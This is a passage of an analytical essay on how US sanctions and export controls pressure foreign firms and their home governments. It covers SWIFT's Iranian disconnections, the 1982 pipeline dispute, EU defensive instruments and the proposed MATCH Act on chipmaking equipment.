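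SWIFT did not publish the number of banks it cut off. AFP reported "several" in an article carried in Inquirer's *US sanctions*, and PYMNTS reported dozens. Mnuchin said Iran could still use the network for humanitarian purposes, according to Jewish Ledger's *The Headlines* (2018), so the cut-off was not quite total.

### What the two cases show about the home government

The main differences are easiest to see side by side.

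| | March 2012 | November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| American threat | A bill that had passed a Senate committee | A law in force, with a Treasury deadline |
| US administration | Reluctant at first, then pressed the EU | Made the threat itself |
| European Union | Ordered the cut-off | Forbade compliance with the American sanctions |
| SWIFT's response | Disconnected the banks two days after announcing the order | Announced the suspension the day after the deadline |
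| SWIFT's stated reason | A legal order from the EU | The stability of the financial system |

In 2012, SWIFT had little to lose by complying, because the EU had made refusal illegal. In 2018, complying risked European penalties and damage to its reputation for neutrality, while refusing risked American sanctions. Both sides of the earlier inequality had grown, but SWIFT suspended the banks, evidently judging that the threatened harm from refusing was still greater.

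The outcome in 2018 suggests that the United States could act alone against a divided Europe once it had a law in place and an administration willing to use it. It doesn't show whether American pressure would have been enough against a united Europe, which Farrell and Newman had doubted.

The comparison also cannot separate the effect of EU opposition from that of the American threat, which grew stronger over the same period. SWIFT had disconnected Iranian banks before, which probably made it easier to do so again. European resistance may have delayed the disconnection, which came about six months after the Treasury's warning, but the Treasury had allowed nearly all of that time.

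FDD mentions another disconnection, which the EU neither ordered nor opposed. In March 2017 SWIFT announced that it would disconnect all the North Korean banks still on its network. The EU had not sanctioned those banks, and a European Commission spokesperson called the decision "a commercial matter for SWIFT". Twenty months before it suspended the Iranian banks, SWIFT had shown that it could remove a country's banks without a legal order from the EU.

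The North Korean case is weaker evidence of American power. FDD does not claim that Washington threatened SWIFT over it, and a handful of North Korean banks can't have brought much business to SWIFT or its members.

### How SWIFT explained itself

SWIFT announced in 2012 that it had been "instructed" to disconnect Iranian banks. Its chief executive at the time, Lázaro Campos, said that the EU decision forced the company to act. Swift (2012) also called the disconnection unprecedented and said that the company's home government had confirmed the obligation.

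Two years later SWIFT turned this into a general policy. When campaigners and politicians called for it to disconnect Russian and Israeli institutions, SWIFT replied on 6 October 2014 that it would not cut off any institution on its own initiative in response to political pressure (Swift 2014). It argued that only competent government bodies could impose sanctions and that, as a company based in the EU, it followed European law.

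SWIFT did hold to that position over Russia. It disconnected a group of Russian banks in 2022, when an EU regulation required it to, and others in 2025 under further EU measures. It could therefore withstand public calls for a disconnection, at least when no government had backed them with a credible penalty.

The 2018 announcement was very different from the one in 2012. SWIFT called the suspension "regrettable" and said it was meant to protect the stability and integrity of the wider financial system. It mentioned neither a legal order nor American sanctions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *SWIFT Suspends Iran Banks* suggests this was probably because SWIFT faced contradictory legal demands and could have incurred European penalties for complying with American law. Admitting that it had obeyed the Treasury might have created evidence against it.

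SWIFT still does not acknowledge that it disconnected Iranian banks in 2018 because of sanctions. Its current public account of sanctions describes the 2018 disconnection as an isolated event that followed "an assessment of the economic situation". The company lists 2012, 2022 and 2025 as the years it disconnected banks for sanctions purposes, but not 2018.

The vague wording is weak evidence that SWIFT acted freely, because one would expect the same wording from a company giving in to a foreign government against its own government's wishes.

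### Other explanations

SWIFT may have been sincerely concerned about stability. If the Treasury had sanctioned the cooperative, banks around the world could have had to choose between their main messaging system and their access to dollars. A director who cared only about keeping payments flowing could have voted to suspend the Iranian banks to avoid that. But the danger to stability would then have come from the American threat, so SWIFT could have been sincere and still have been coerced.

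FDD offered SWIFT a different justification. SWIFT's corporate rules let it remove a user whose conduct breaches generally accepted business principles, and FDD argued that financing terrorism and weapons programmes plainly did so. SWIFT could have used this rule at any time after it reconnected the banks in 2016, but it did not do so until the American deadline, and even then it did not publicly accuse the banks of misconduct.

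Iranian banks might have lost their foreign partners even without the SWIFT cutoff. A SWIFT connection is of little use to a bank if nobody will answer its messages. When the EU lifted its sanctions in January 2016, MEED expected foreign banks to remain very cautious because other sanctions were still in place. If many of them did stay away, Iran was using SWIFT only lightly when its banks were suspended in 2018, so SWIFT and its members lost less by complying.

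This could explain why SWIFT gave in with little resistance, but it doesn't explain the timing. Whatever foreign banks thought of Iranian business, SWIFT had served the Iranian banks for more than two and a half years, and it announced their suspension on the day American sanctions returned. Washington also thought the connection was worth cutting. FDD warned that European plans to keep trading with Iran relied heavily on SWIFT.

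The caution of foreign banks was also partly a result of American pressure. They had seen the United States fine BNP Paribas, and a bank that avoids Iran for fear of an American fine has not decided independently. Holmey reports in *Euromoney* that most observers thought SWIFT was complying with Washington when it suspended the banks in 2018. The timing and the explicit threat make this the best explanation.

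American pressure probably determined when the EU acted in 2012 and may have determined whether it acted at all. The EU had not banned messaging services in its earlier rounds of sanctions, and it imposed the ban within six weeks of the Senate committee's vote. The strongest alternative explanation is that Europe wanted the cut-off for its own reasons. EU governments were tightening sanctions on Iran at the time, and SWIFT had asked for a legal framework.

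### The effect on Iran's oil exports

Iran's oil exports fell sharply in 2012. It is hard to say how much of the fall resulted from Iranian banks losing access to SWIFT, because the EU also embargoed Iranian oil that year and the United States was pressing Asian customers to buy less.

These measures affected the same sales. Suppose a refinery stopped buying 100,000 barrels a day from Iran after its government told it to stop and its bank became unable to send the payment. Either would have been enough to end the purchases, so crediting each measure with the full 100,000 barrels would count the loss twice, and dividing the barrels between them would be arbitrary. Estimating each measure's separate effect would require buyers that faced only one of them, but the two came within months of each other, and disconnecting a bank affected customers everywhere.

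Officials at the time spoke only of the sanctions' total effect. In a March 2012 statement that FDD quotes, Geithner said the sanctions discouraged countries from buying Iranian oil and made paying for it much harder. He called the "combined impact" very substantial.

Patrick Clawson of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, a think tank, was bolder, judging in *Impact of SWIFT decision immediate, significant* (2012) that the SWIFT decision was at least as significant as the earlier oil sanctions. His assessment was a forecast, published on 15 March, two days before the banks lost their connections.

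The wider economic figures also don't isolate the effect of losing SWIFT. Mark Malloch Brown, a former UN deputy secretary-general, and the economist Harry Gibson wrote in 2014 that Iran's economy had shrunk by 5.8% in 2012, and they attributed the damage to the loss of SWIFT "and other measures".

The evidence is better on how the cut-off made payments more difficult. Iran could still trade, but its companies turned to *hawala*, an informal system in which brokers in different countries settle debts among themselves, which made transactions slower and more expensive. An American radio reporter said in 2013 that Iran almost had to bring its foreign earnings home in suitcases of cash.

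The uncertainty matters less for judging the pressure on SWIFT than for judging the pressure on Iran, because the United States got SWIFT to disconnect the banks whether or not this reduced Iran's oil sales.

### Iranian banks since September 2025

The EU has since gone back to sanctioning Iranian banks. Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of violating the nuclear agreement and started the process that restored United Nations sanctions at the end of September 2025. The EU then froze the assets of Iran's central bank and other Iranian banks (Al-Monitor, *EU confirms it has reinstated sanctions against Iran*, 2025). According to Baker McKenzie's *Sanctions on Iran reinstated following triggering of JCPOA snapback by E3*, the EU went well beyond what the UN sanctions required.

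The new measures again prohibit European companies from providing specialised financial messaging services to anyone on the list. Steptoe's *The EU reimposes nuclear related sanctions on Iran* puts the number of relisted people and organisations at more than 200. European banks may no longer open new correspondent relationships with Iranian banks. In such a relationship, one bank holds an account at another to make payments abroad.

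SWIFT is therefore under a legal order from the EU, its home jurisdiction, as it was in 2012, and no longer needs to cite financial stability as its reason for a cut-off. Its public account of sanctions mentions no new disconnection of Iranian banks after September 2025. Many of those banks may have stayed disconnected since the 2018 suspension.

Relations between Washington and Tehran changed abruptly in 2026, and American pressure moved to other parts of the payment system. In June the two presidents signed a memorandum that provided for removing all American sanctions on an agreed schedule, with 60-day waivers in the meantime. PYMNTS reported that lawyers and former officials still expected banks to be slow to return. On 24 August the Treasury launched Operation Economic Outcast, a new campaign to isolate Iran.

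This campaign targets foreign banks directly. On 5 October the Treasury warned that it could, at any time and without notice, penalise any foreign bank that deals with sanctioned Iranian banks, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Expands Operation Economic Outcast Toolbox With Focus on Foreign Financial Institutions*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already claimed, in a post reproduced in Shafaq News' *US sends teams worldwide to press Iran restrictions* (2026), that leading commercial banks in the United Arab Emirates and Turkey had stopped doing business with Iran. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the post does not name the banks.

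Iranian money still moves through American banks. The Treasury identified about $9 billion that did so in 2024, according to Mint's *How billions in Iranian money passes through US banks*. Iran uses front companies that hold accounts at foreign banks, which in turn have accounts in the United States. When a Dubai bank sends a payment for one of these companies, it uses its own SWIFT connection. Disconnecting every bank in Iran would not stop that message, because it need not name an Iranian bank.

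## Whether home governments could protect firms from American pressure

In 2018 the EU forbade SWIFT to comply with American sanctions on Iran, but SWIFT suspended the Iranian banks anyway. European governments had protected their firms more successfully in 1982, when the United States tried to stop them from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The firms delivered the equipment, and the United States lifted its sanctions within five months.

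### The gas pipeline dispute of 1982

The pipeline was to run about 3,000 miles from Siberia and roughly triple Soviet gas exports to Western Europe. French, West German, Italian and British firms had contracts for the compressor stations that would push the gas along. All of these firms relied on patents held by the American company General Electric (GE) for a crucial component, as Hardt and Gold (1982) explained to the US Congress in *Soviet Gas Pipeline*.

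President Reagan feared that the pipeline would make America's allies dependent on Soviet gas. After Poland imposed martial law in December 1981, he barred American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which stopped GE from exporting its rotors. But a French firm, Alsthom-Atlantique, had a GE licence to make the same rotors, so in June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American licences.

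European governments wanted both the gas and the orders, and they told their firms to carry on. On 2 August the British trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, announced that he had used the Protection of Trading Interests Act, passed two years earlier, to forbid four named companies to comply with the embargo. Another peer put the jobs at stake at about 3,000, and a third said that unemployment was close to 20% in Clydebank, where one of the four companies, John Brown, made its turbines (Hansard 1982).

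France had a harder case in Dresser France, whose parent company in Dallas had told it to stop work. The French government used a 1959 law that let it requisition a company's services for national needs, and ordered Dresser France to fulfil its contract for 21 compressors. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt made only a formal request to West German firms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The pipeline quagmire*.

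As each shipment left, the United States penalised the firms involved.

| Firm | What its home government did | American penalty in 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Dresser France, Creusot-Loire (France) | Ordered delivery | August: no American goods, services or technology of any kind |
| Nuovo Pignone (Italy) | Declared that contracts would be honoured | September: no American oil and gas equipment or technology |
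| John Brown (Britain) | Forbade compliance with the embargo | September: the same limited ban |
| AEG-Kanis, Mannesmann Anlagenbau (West Germany) | Requested delivery | October: the same limited ban |

The penalties became milder after the first two because four senior officials, including the secretaries of state and commerce, advised Reagan to soften them. An official explained the leniency toward John Brown in a newspaper report archived by Papers Past: "The full denial order could destroy the firm, and the British are good allies." John Brown's defiance is therefore weak evidence that a firm can withstand American pressure, since Washington chose not to impose a penalty that might have ruined it.

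Even the limited ban hurt the firms. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, later told Parliament that they had been incurring heavy penalties for trying to fulfil existing contracts (Hansard, *Soviet pipeline sanctions*).

### What Washington got for lifting the sanctions

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November and announced an agreement with the allies. He listed three immediate commitments in his address (Reagan Library, 1982). The allies would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, they would tighten controls on strategic exports, and they would monitor their financial dealings with the Soviet Union and try to align their export credit policies.

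The promise about gas did not affect the disputed pipeline, because West Germany had already agreed to its purchases in November 1981 and France in January 1982. According to declassified minutes of the National Security Council (1982), one ally wanted an assurance that contracts covered by its "pause for reflection" would not count as new. The ally's name is blacked out, but Italy had announced a pause in those words.

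The minutes of a meeting four days before the announcement show that some of Reagan's advisers thought he was getting little. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the allied paper "an agreement to consider an agreement", apart from the commitment on gas contracts. Secretary of State George Shultz had a higher opinion of it, but he acknowledged that the improvements to export controls were already in progress. He also expected the Soviets to finish the pipeline eventually and did not want the sanctions in force when they did, because that would look like failure.

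Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige wanted to end the sanctions for a different reason. He thought they were at their most effective and would weaken within a couple of years as companies found ways around them. Meanwhile, European firms were taking business from American ones. Weinberger replied that nobody had managed to replace GE's rotors in the four months since June. He wanted to suspend the June measures rather than cancel them, so that Washington would keep some leverage, but Reagan cancelled them.

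When reporters asked Reagan that day whether he had caved in, he answered that the sanctions "have served their purpose" (another Reagan Library transcript, 1982). President François Mitterrand said France had no part in the accord (NZPA-Reuter, *France remains apart from gasline accord*). Both men had reasons to describe the outcome as they did, so what happened afterwards is better evidence.

Reagan's directive of 29 November, the White House's *East-West Economic Relations and Poland-Related Sanctions* (1982), sought an agreement to buy no Soviet gas beyond the amounts contracted from the pipeline's first strand. By July 1983 the allies had agreed only to avoid "undue dependence" on one supplier, encourage talks on Norwegian and North American gas, and review progress every year. The CIA's *Public Information Strategy for Highlighting Results of East-West Economic Work Program* (1983)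 acknowledges that these conclusions were not legally binding. The paper also lists a minimum interest rate of 12.4% on official credit to the Soviet Union among the results, but that rate dates from July 1982, before the November agreement.

The United States got some coordination it had wanted since 1981, and Weinberger may have been right that the allies would not have acted without the pain of the sanctions. But the allies did not abandon the contracts. The United States did not give up its claim to regulate foreign firms that used American technology, and when the Europeans proposed a joint study of that question, American negotiators kept the study out of the agreement.

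### The Blocking Statute

The EU's general answer to such claims is the Blocking Statute, a regulation it adopted in November 1996 after Congress passed a law against foreigners who dealt in property confiscated by Cuba. The EU also challenged the American law at the World Trade Organization. The two sides settled, the United States refrained from applying the law to Europeans, and the statute was almost unused for two decades.

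The statute covers only the foreign laws listed in its annex. For those laws, the consolidated text, EUR-Lex's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (2018), does four main things:

- it forbids EU residents and companies to comply, whether directly, through a subsidiary or by deliberate omission;
- it denies effect in the EU to foreign judgments based on the listed laws;
- it lets anyone harmed by those laws recover damages, including legal costs, from whoever caused the harm;
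- it requires each member state to set penalties that are "effective, proportional and dissuasive".

A successful claimant can have the other side's assets in the EU seized and sold, including shares in European companies. This could deter a private company from suing Europeans under the American law on Cuba. It protects firms less against secondary sanctions, because the harm comes from the US government and states are generally immune from such claims in foreign courts.

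Companies can ask the European Commission for permission to comply with American demands, in full or in part, if refusing would seriously damage their interests or those of the EU. A committee of member states considers the Commission's draft decision. The ban on complying still applies while the application is pending, so a company that obeys the statute remains exposed to American penalties. A refusal leaves the company exposed, as the Dutch law firm De Brauw (2022) points out, while approval allows it to do what the American government wanted.

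The EU updated the annex on 7 August 2018, as American sanctions began to return. The annex now lists four American acts and one set of regulations on Iran, including the act that threatened SWIFT.

### What the Bank Melli ruling left to firms

The statute does not require anyone to start doing business with Iran, and companies may stop for commercial reasons. It is hard to determine whether a company left because Iran was unprofitable or because it feared the US Treasury. A German dispute brought this question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

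Bank Melli Iran, a state bank with a branch in Germany, bought telephone and internet services from Telekom Deutschland. In 2018 the United States put the bank back on its sanctions list, and Telekom ended all its contracts with the bank before they were due to expire. Telekom gave no reason and had no permission from the European Commission. Its parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its turnover in the United States.

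Bank Melli sued. The first court ordered Telekom to keep providing the services until the ordinary notice period ran out, but allowed it to end them then. The bank appealed, and the higher court in Hamburg asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to read the statute. The Court answered in three parts in its *Judgment in Case C-124/20* (2021).

First, the ban on compliance applies even if no American official has given the company an order. A company that drops an Iranian customer because it has read the American law is complying with that law. Second, a company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence initially suggests that it was obeying the listed sanctions, it must prove that it was not. Under German procedure, the burden of proof would otherwise have fallen on the bank, which could hardly have known what Telekom's managers discussed.

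The third part limits the other two. A national court may annul the termination, which would keep the contract in force, but only if doing so would not cause the company disproportionate economic loss. The court must weigh the statute's aims against the likelihood and size of that loss. It may also consider whether the company asked for an exemption.

After the ruling, a company in Telekom's position could apply for an exemption, show that it had dropped its Iranian customer for a reason other than American sanctions, or argue that keeping the customer would cost too much. The second option gives the company a motive to keep any mention of the sanctions out of its records and announcements. The third weakens the statute's protection as the American threat grows, because a court would have more reason to let the company give in if Washington could credibly threaten to destroy half its business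 than if it faced a small fine.

### INSTEX

European governments also tried to make trade with Iran less dependent on banks that feared American penalties. In January 2019 France, Germany and the United Kingdom created the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX), a state-owned company that would match payments within Europe against payments within Iran.

Suppose a German company sells €1 million of medicine to an Iranian hospital, while an Italian company buys €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian farm. Normally the hospital would pay the German company and the Italian company would pay the farm, which would take two transfers between Europe and Iran. Under INSTEX, the Italian company's money would go to the German company, and a partner institution in Iran would pass the hospital's money to the farm. Both sellers would be paid without any money moving between Europe and Iran,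 in dollars or any other currency.

The method works only to the extent that trade is balanced. If Europe sells Iran €3 million of goods and buys €1 million, European buyers' payments can cover only a third of what European sellers are owed. Iran's oil sales could have filled the gap, but European purchases ended in May 2019, when the United States cancelled its sanctions waivers. European governments never worked out how to supply the missing euros, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*.

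INSTEX completed one reported transaction, a sale of about €500,000 of blood treatment medication in March 2020. The American laws listed in the Blocking Statute contain several exceptions for medicine, so this sale did not test whether INSTEX could protect trade that Washington was determined to stop. INSTEX could not hide what was being sold, and an exporter of forbidden machinery would still have risked sanctions.

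The shareholders, by then ten European governments, voted to dissolve the company on 9 March 2023. In a joint statement published by the UK government (2023), Britain, France and Germany said Iran had agreed to only one transaction and blocked every other proposal for political reasons. The account in Bourse & Bazaar, by an author who had helped propose the scheme, puts most of the blame on Europe, saying that finance ministries and central banks were reluctant to blunt American sanctions and that the company received too little investment to support the billions of dollars in trade it was meant for. The two explanations are compatible, because Iranian officials had less reason to cooperate with a channel that carried no oil and that its owners hardly funded.

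### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's newest defence, the Anti-Coercion Instrument (Regulation 2023/2675), targets the coercing state instead of the firm. It came into force on 27 December 2023 and applies when a non-EU country uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act.

The Commission investigates, normally for up to four months, and may propose that the Council declare the measure coercive. The Council decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 member states representing 65% of the EU's population. One government therefore can't veto the finding, although it can veto EU sanctions. If talks then fail, the Commission can impose countermeasures, including tariffs, limits on imports, exports and investment, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on services, intellectual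 property and access to financial markets.

The EU did not use the instrument in its 2025 tariff dispute with the United States, and that July it accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland. French President Emmanuel Macron urged the EU to use the instrument, but Trump withdrew the threat within days. The EU had still never activated the instrument at that point.

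The instrument's trigger fits pressure on governments better than pressure on firms. If Washington threatens SWIFT's directors to change what SWIFT does, Washington is not obviously seeking an act of the EU. The trigger would apply much more clearly if Washington threatened tariffs on Dutch goods unless the Dutch government withheld a signature for some chips. A threat to stop sharing intelligence would probably fall outside the instrument, because it does not affect trade or investment. The procedure is also slow for a system of monthly licences, because several rounds of licences could expire before the Council voted.

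### Why a penalty at home does not outweigh the American market

A domestic ban on compliance raises the cost of giving in (*C* in the earlier inequality), but usually by very little compared with the American threat. In Germany, the maximum fine for breaking the Blocking Statute is €500,000, and the authorities had apparently imposed none by 2024. If a company's American business is worth €5 billion and refusing Washington's demand adds even a one in 1,000 chance of losing it, the expected loss is €5 million, ten times the maximum fine.

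Home governments could raise the fine for complying with American demands until it matched the American threat. They would then be threatening to ruin their own company for giving in to a foreign government out of fear, and the Court of Justice's proportionality test suggests that European courts would be reluctant to uphold such a fine. Damages and annulled contracts can make compliance more expensive, but they deter a company only if it believes that someone will sue and win.

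The British and French orders of 1982 also relied on domestic law, so the law alone does not explain why they worked. Both governments wanted the contracts fulfilled, and they addressed their orders to particular companies with goods ready to ship. Washington limited its penalties because it feared ruining an ally's firm, and American companies were also losing business. Most importantly, the European governments bargained with Washington until it lifted the penalties. In 2018 they opposed the sanctions but could not get them removed, so each company had to judge the danger for itself.

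A government that held a licensing key itself would be better placed than a firm to resist American pressure. It would have no American sales division to protect and no foreign shareholders urging it to comply. It could spread a loss across its whole budget, and it could retaliate. It would also decide for itself whether to sign, so it would not have to work out a frightened company's motives.

But Washington can threaten a state with more than it can threaten a firm with, including tariffs on all the country's exports and the loss of military support. In 1982 the European governments decided to defy the embargo, but their firms suffered the direct penalties. A government holding a key would bear the penalties for its own decision. If it had a private contractor operate its share of the key, and the contractor depended on American customers or components, Washington could press the contractor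 first. The government might then need something like France's power of requisition to keep the share working.

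## How American export rules reach machines made abroad

When the United States lifted its pipeline sanctions in 1982, it kept its claim that American export law could apply to goods made abroad with American technology. Today it makes that claim through the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations. If these regulations cover a machine, nobody may send it to certain buyers without an American licence, even if a Dutch company built it in the Netherlands and ships it directly to China.

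A foreign machine can fall under American export regulations because of its American content (the de minimis rule) or because it was made with American technology (the foreign direct product rule). The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, would use both rules to pressure the Netherlands and Japan.

### The de minimis rule

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made item falls under American export law if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. The limit is usually 25%, including for China, but 10% for a few embargoed countries such as Iran. Content counts as controlled only if it would need an American licence to go to the same destination by itself, so ordinary American screws in a machine bound for China don't count.

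Suppose a Dutch company sells a Chinese chipmaker a $50 million machine that contains $10 million of controlled American parts, or 20% of its price. If the limit on the American share is 25%, the American rule doesn't apply, and the company needs only whatever permission Dutch law requires. If the limit is zero, the company also needs an American licence, which the Commerce Department can refuse.

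The limit also affects how easily a company can escape the rule. If the machine contained $15 million of American parts, or 30%, the company could get down to 25% by replacing $2.5 million of them with foreign parts of the same price. With a limit of zero, it would have to replace all of them, including any that only an American firm can make.

During President Trump's first term, a Chinese customer was waiting for one of ASML's most advanced machines. The machine's American content was below the 25% limit, so the United States could not block the sale on its own and had to take the matter to the Dutch government, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion article by amuse on X that opposes the bill.

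In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed that obstacle for some of ASML's less advanced machines. These machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and print fine patterns through a layer of water, a technique called immersion lithography. The department set the limit at zero for certain immersion machines bound for advanced chip production, unless the exporting country controlled the machines itself.

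### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule can apply to an item that contains no American parts. If a factory in Taiwan makes chips with an etching machine from California, the chips are the product of American equipment, so the United States can require a licence before the factory sends them to a buyer on a US export-restriction list.

The rule is decades old, but its use against Huawei in 2020 showed how much trade it could stop. The United States had restricted American sales to Huawei in 2019, but the Chinese company could still have its own chip designs made in Taiwan. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended the rule to Huawei-designed chips that foreign factories made with American equipment or software. In August it added chips designed by other companies if they were bound for Huawei.

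TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's most advanced chips, stopped supplying Huawei that September. TSMC depended on American machines and had large American customers, and its government did not forbid it to comply. The case shows how far the rule can reach, but it is weak evidence of what a firm would do if its home government objected.

In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the rule to chipmaking equipment. One new version covered specified types of machine bound for China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Another covered a wider range of equipment bound for particular Chinese factories and toolmakers. Both could apply to a machine merely because it contained a chip made with American technology. Every modern chipmaking machine contains chips, and American software or equipment is used to make nearly all of them, so the rule could reach nearly any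 advanced machine, wherever it was built.

### Why an exemption puts pressure on allies

The December 2024 rules did not require a licence for machines exported from about thirty countries whose own controls the United States judged equivalent. These countries included the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan.

This kind of exemption gives an ally a reason to agree because it changes what the ally would lose by agreeing. Suppose a toolmaker sells ten machines a year, at $50 million each, to Chinese factories that Washington wants to cut off. The company loses $500 million in sales whether its government adopts matching controls or refuses and leaves the American rule to block them. But if its government refuses, American officials also decide on the company's other sales to China.

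In the earlier inequality, the exemption lowers *C*, the cost of complying, because the ally would lose the sales either way. This holds only if the company would obey the American rule against its government's wishes. A company that could build its machines without American parts might ignore the rule, and its government would then have a real choice about whether to comply.

The exemption also lets a government present its agreement as a way of regaining authority over its own exports. ASML told shareholders in September 2024 that two of its immersion models would still need licences, but from the Dutch government instead of the American one, because the Netherlands had updated its controls. amuse on X cites this as a success for flexible pressure.

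Rules described as "equivalent" still differed between countries. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips, while the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still may. The United States had previously tightened its own rules and given the Netherlands and Japan time to catch up. ChinaTalk reports that Congress now thinks this grace period is over.

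### What the MATCH Act would require

Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April with three colleagues from both parties. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington State Republican, rewrote his own House version for the Foreign Affairs Committee in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

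Both texts refer to an "allied supplier country" rather than naming the Netherlands or Japan. The term covers any country that makes the covered equipment and is not a country of concern such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. American officials would list machines and factories, press the allied suppliers to adopt matching controls, and report to Congress by a deadline on which had done so.

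| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days, or about eight months |
| One-time waiver | Up to 90 more days | Up to 60 more days |
| Lithography machines | All DUV immersion machines | Machines that match specified entries in the American control list |
| Chinese chipmakers covered by name or legal reference | SMIC, ChangXin Memory, Yangtze Memory, Huawei and Hua Hong | SMIC, ChangXin Memory and Yangtze Memory, at sites already under American restrictions |
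| Licence applications for servicing | Officials must deny them | Officials presume denial |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the Senate version would give allies until 31 May, or until 29 August with the full waiver. The House version would give them until 29 August, or until 28 October with the waiver. Under either version, officials could grant a waiver only if they certified that the ally was already taking concrete steps to adopt the controls.

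Both texts would cover advanced chip factories run by any Chinese company, as well as Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment. The Senate bill would also cover those companies' partners, even those that have only a joint research agreement with one of them. Both texts leave out existing factories in China that belong to foreign companies, such as those of the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix.

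The restrictions on countrywide sales cover more than lithography machines. The Senate bill, unlike the House text, names tools for cryogenic etching and for depositing cobalt. Other machines are also restricted if officials find that no country of concern makes comparable ones in volume. Under the Senate bill, "in volume" means enough to meet 75% of demand from all the countries of concern, and a Chinese machine is comparable only if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to use it.

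Both texts require a licence for servicing, although people often call the provision a ban. Under the Senate bill, officials must deny the licence, whereas the House text sets a presumption of denial that leaves some room for exceptions. Servicing covers nearly everything that keeps a machine working, including repairs, software updates, training and remote advice. A chip factory that stockpiles machines before a deadline will still need repairs when faults occur later. In this respect, control over servicing resembles chip licensing more closely than a sales ban does, because the supplier keeps some power over equipment it has already delivered.

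### What would happen to an ally that did not align

If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to equipment from that country. The House text lists several ways to do so. The department could claim jurisdiction over the machines directly, restrict how foreign toolmakers use essential American components, or remove the exemptions that allied countries now have.

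Both texts set the de minimis limit at zero, so American law would cover the Dutch machine with 20% American content and even one with 1%. They also cover any foreign machine containing a chip that was "presumptively" designed or produced with technology subject to American export law. To avoid the rules, a toolmaker would probably have to prove where its chips came from and how they were made.

The House text also requires officials to write to the heads of the toolmakers concerned, explaining their new legal obligations and the penalties for violating them. The United States would press governments first and then companies, which have less reason to resist, as SWIFT's decision in 2018 suggests.

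The two versions differ in how automatic the penalty would be. Under the House text, officials who could not certify that every ally had aligned would have to list those that had not, and the controls would follow. Under the Senate bill, they would also have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine national security. A president who wanted to avoid a confrontation could ask officials to withhold that certification, although the bill does not specify what would happen if they did.

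An automatic penalty raises *p*, the chance of punishment after a refusal. Pauly's assurance dilemma remains, because the bill gives allies less assurance about *q*, the chance of punishment after compliance. An ally that met the deadline would avoid the new controls. If it complied late, officials "may" lift the controls. If it later weakened its rules, officials "shall" restore the controls within 60 days of finding that it had. The list of machines and factories would also be reviewed every year, so an ally that had matched this year's list might face a longer one next year.

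### The bill's progress through Congress

The House bill originally gave allies 150 days too, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH)* (2026). AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, 20 days after its introduction. The vote was 36 to 8.

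The sponsors then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. On 13 July Ricketts and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, filed the amendment, which the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026) lists as number 6585. By late November the Senate's version of the defence bill included the MATCH Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

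On 12 November, the chairmen of the House committees on foreign affairs, intelligence and competition with China had jointly called for the measure's inclusion. Ricketts's spokeswoman said on 25 November that his office expected the final bill to contain it (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The Dutch government was openly lobbying against the measure.

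The Trump administration had not endorsed the bill. The Korea Times reports that officials had given technical feedback on it, and amuse on X cites reports that the White House wanted it narrowed to equipment for advanced chips. In early December Congress still had to decide whether to keep the measure in the defence bill, and Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* predicted a decision within a few weeks.

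### The argument that existing controls have gaps

Supporters argue that Chinese companies exploit the differences between American and allied rules. When controls apply to individual factories, a company can buy a machine for an older plant and later move it to one that makes advanced chips. Supporters think controls on whole companies would prevent this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The article quotes Representative Bill Huizenga, who says China is using allied equipment to modernise its military, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who says attempts to exploit the gaps are widespread.

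Chinese demand for the machines has grown. Chinese buyers accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times, though the share has since fallen. The newspaper cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC uses some of its machines to make Huawei's AI processors. On these figures, China can still buy a great deal of equipment, but most of the machines may be producing ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

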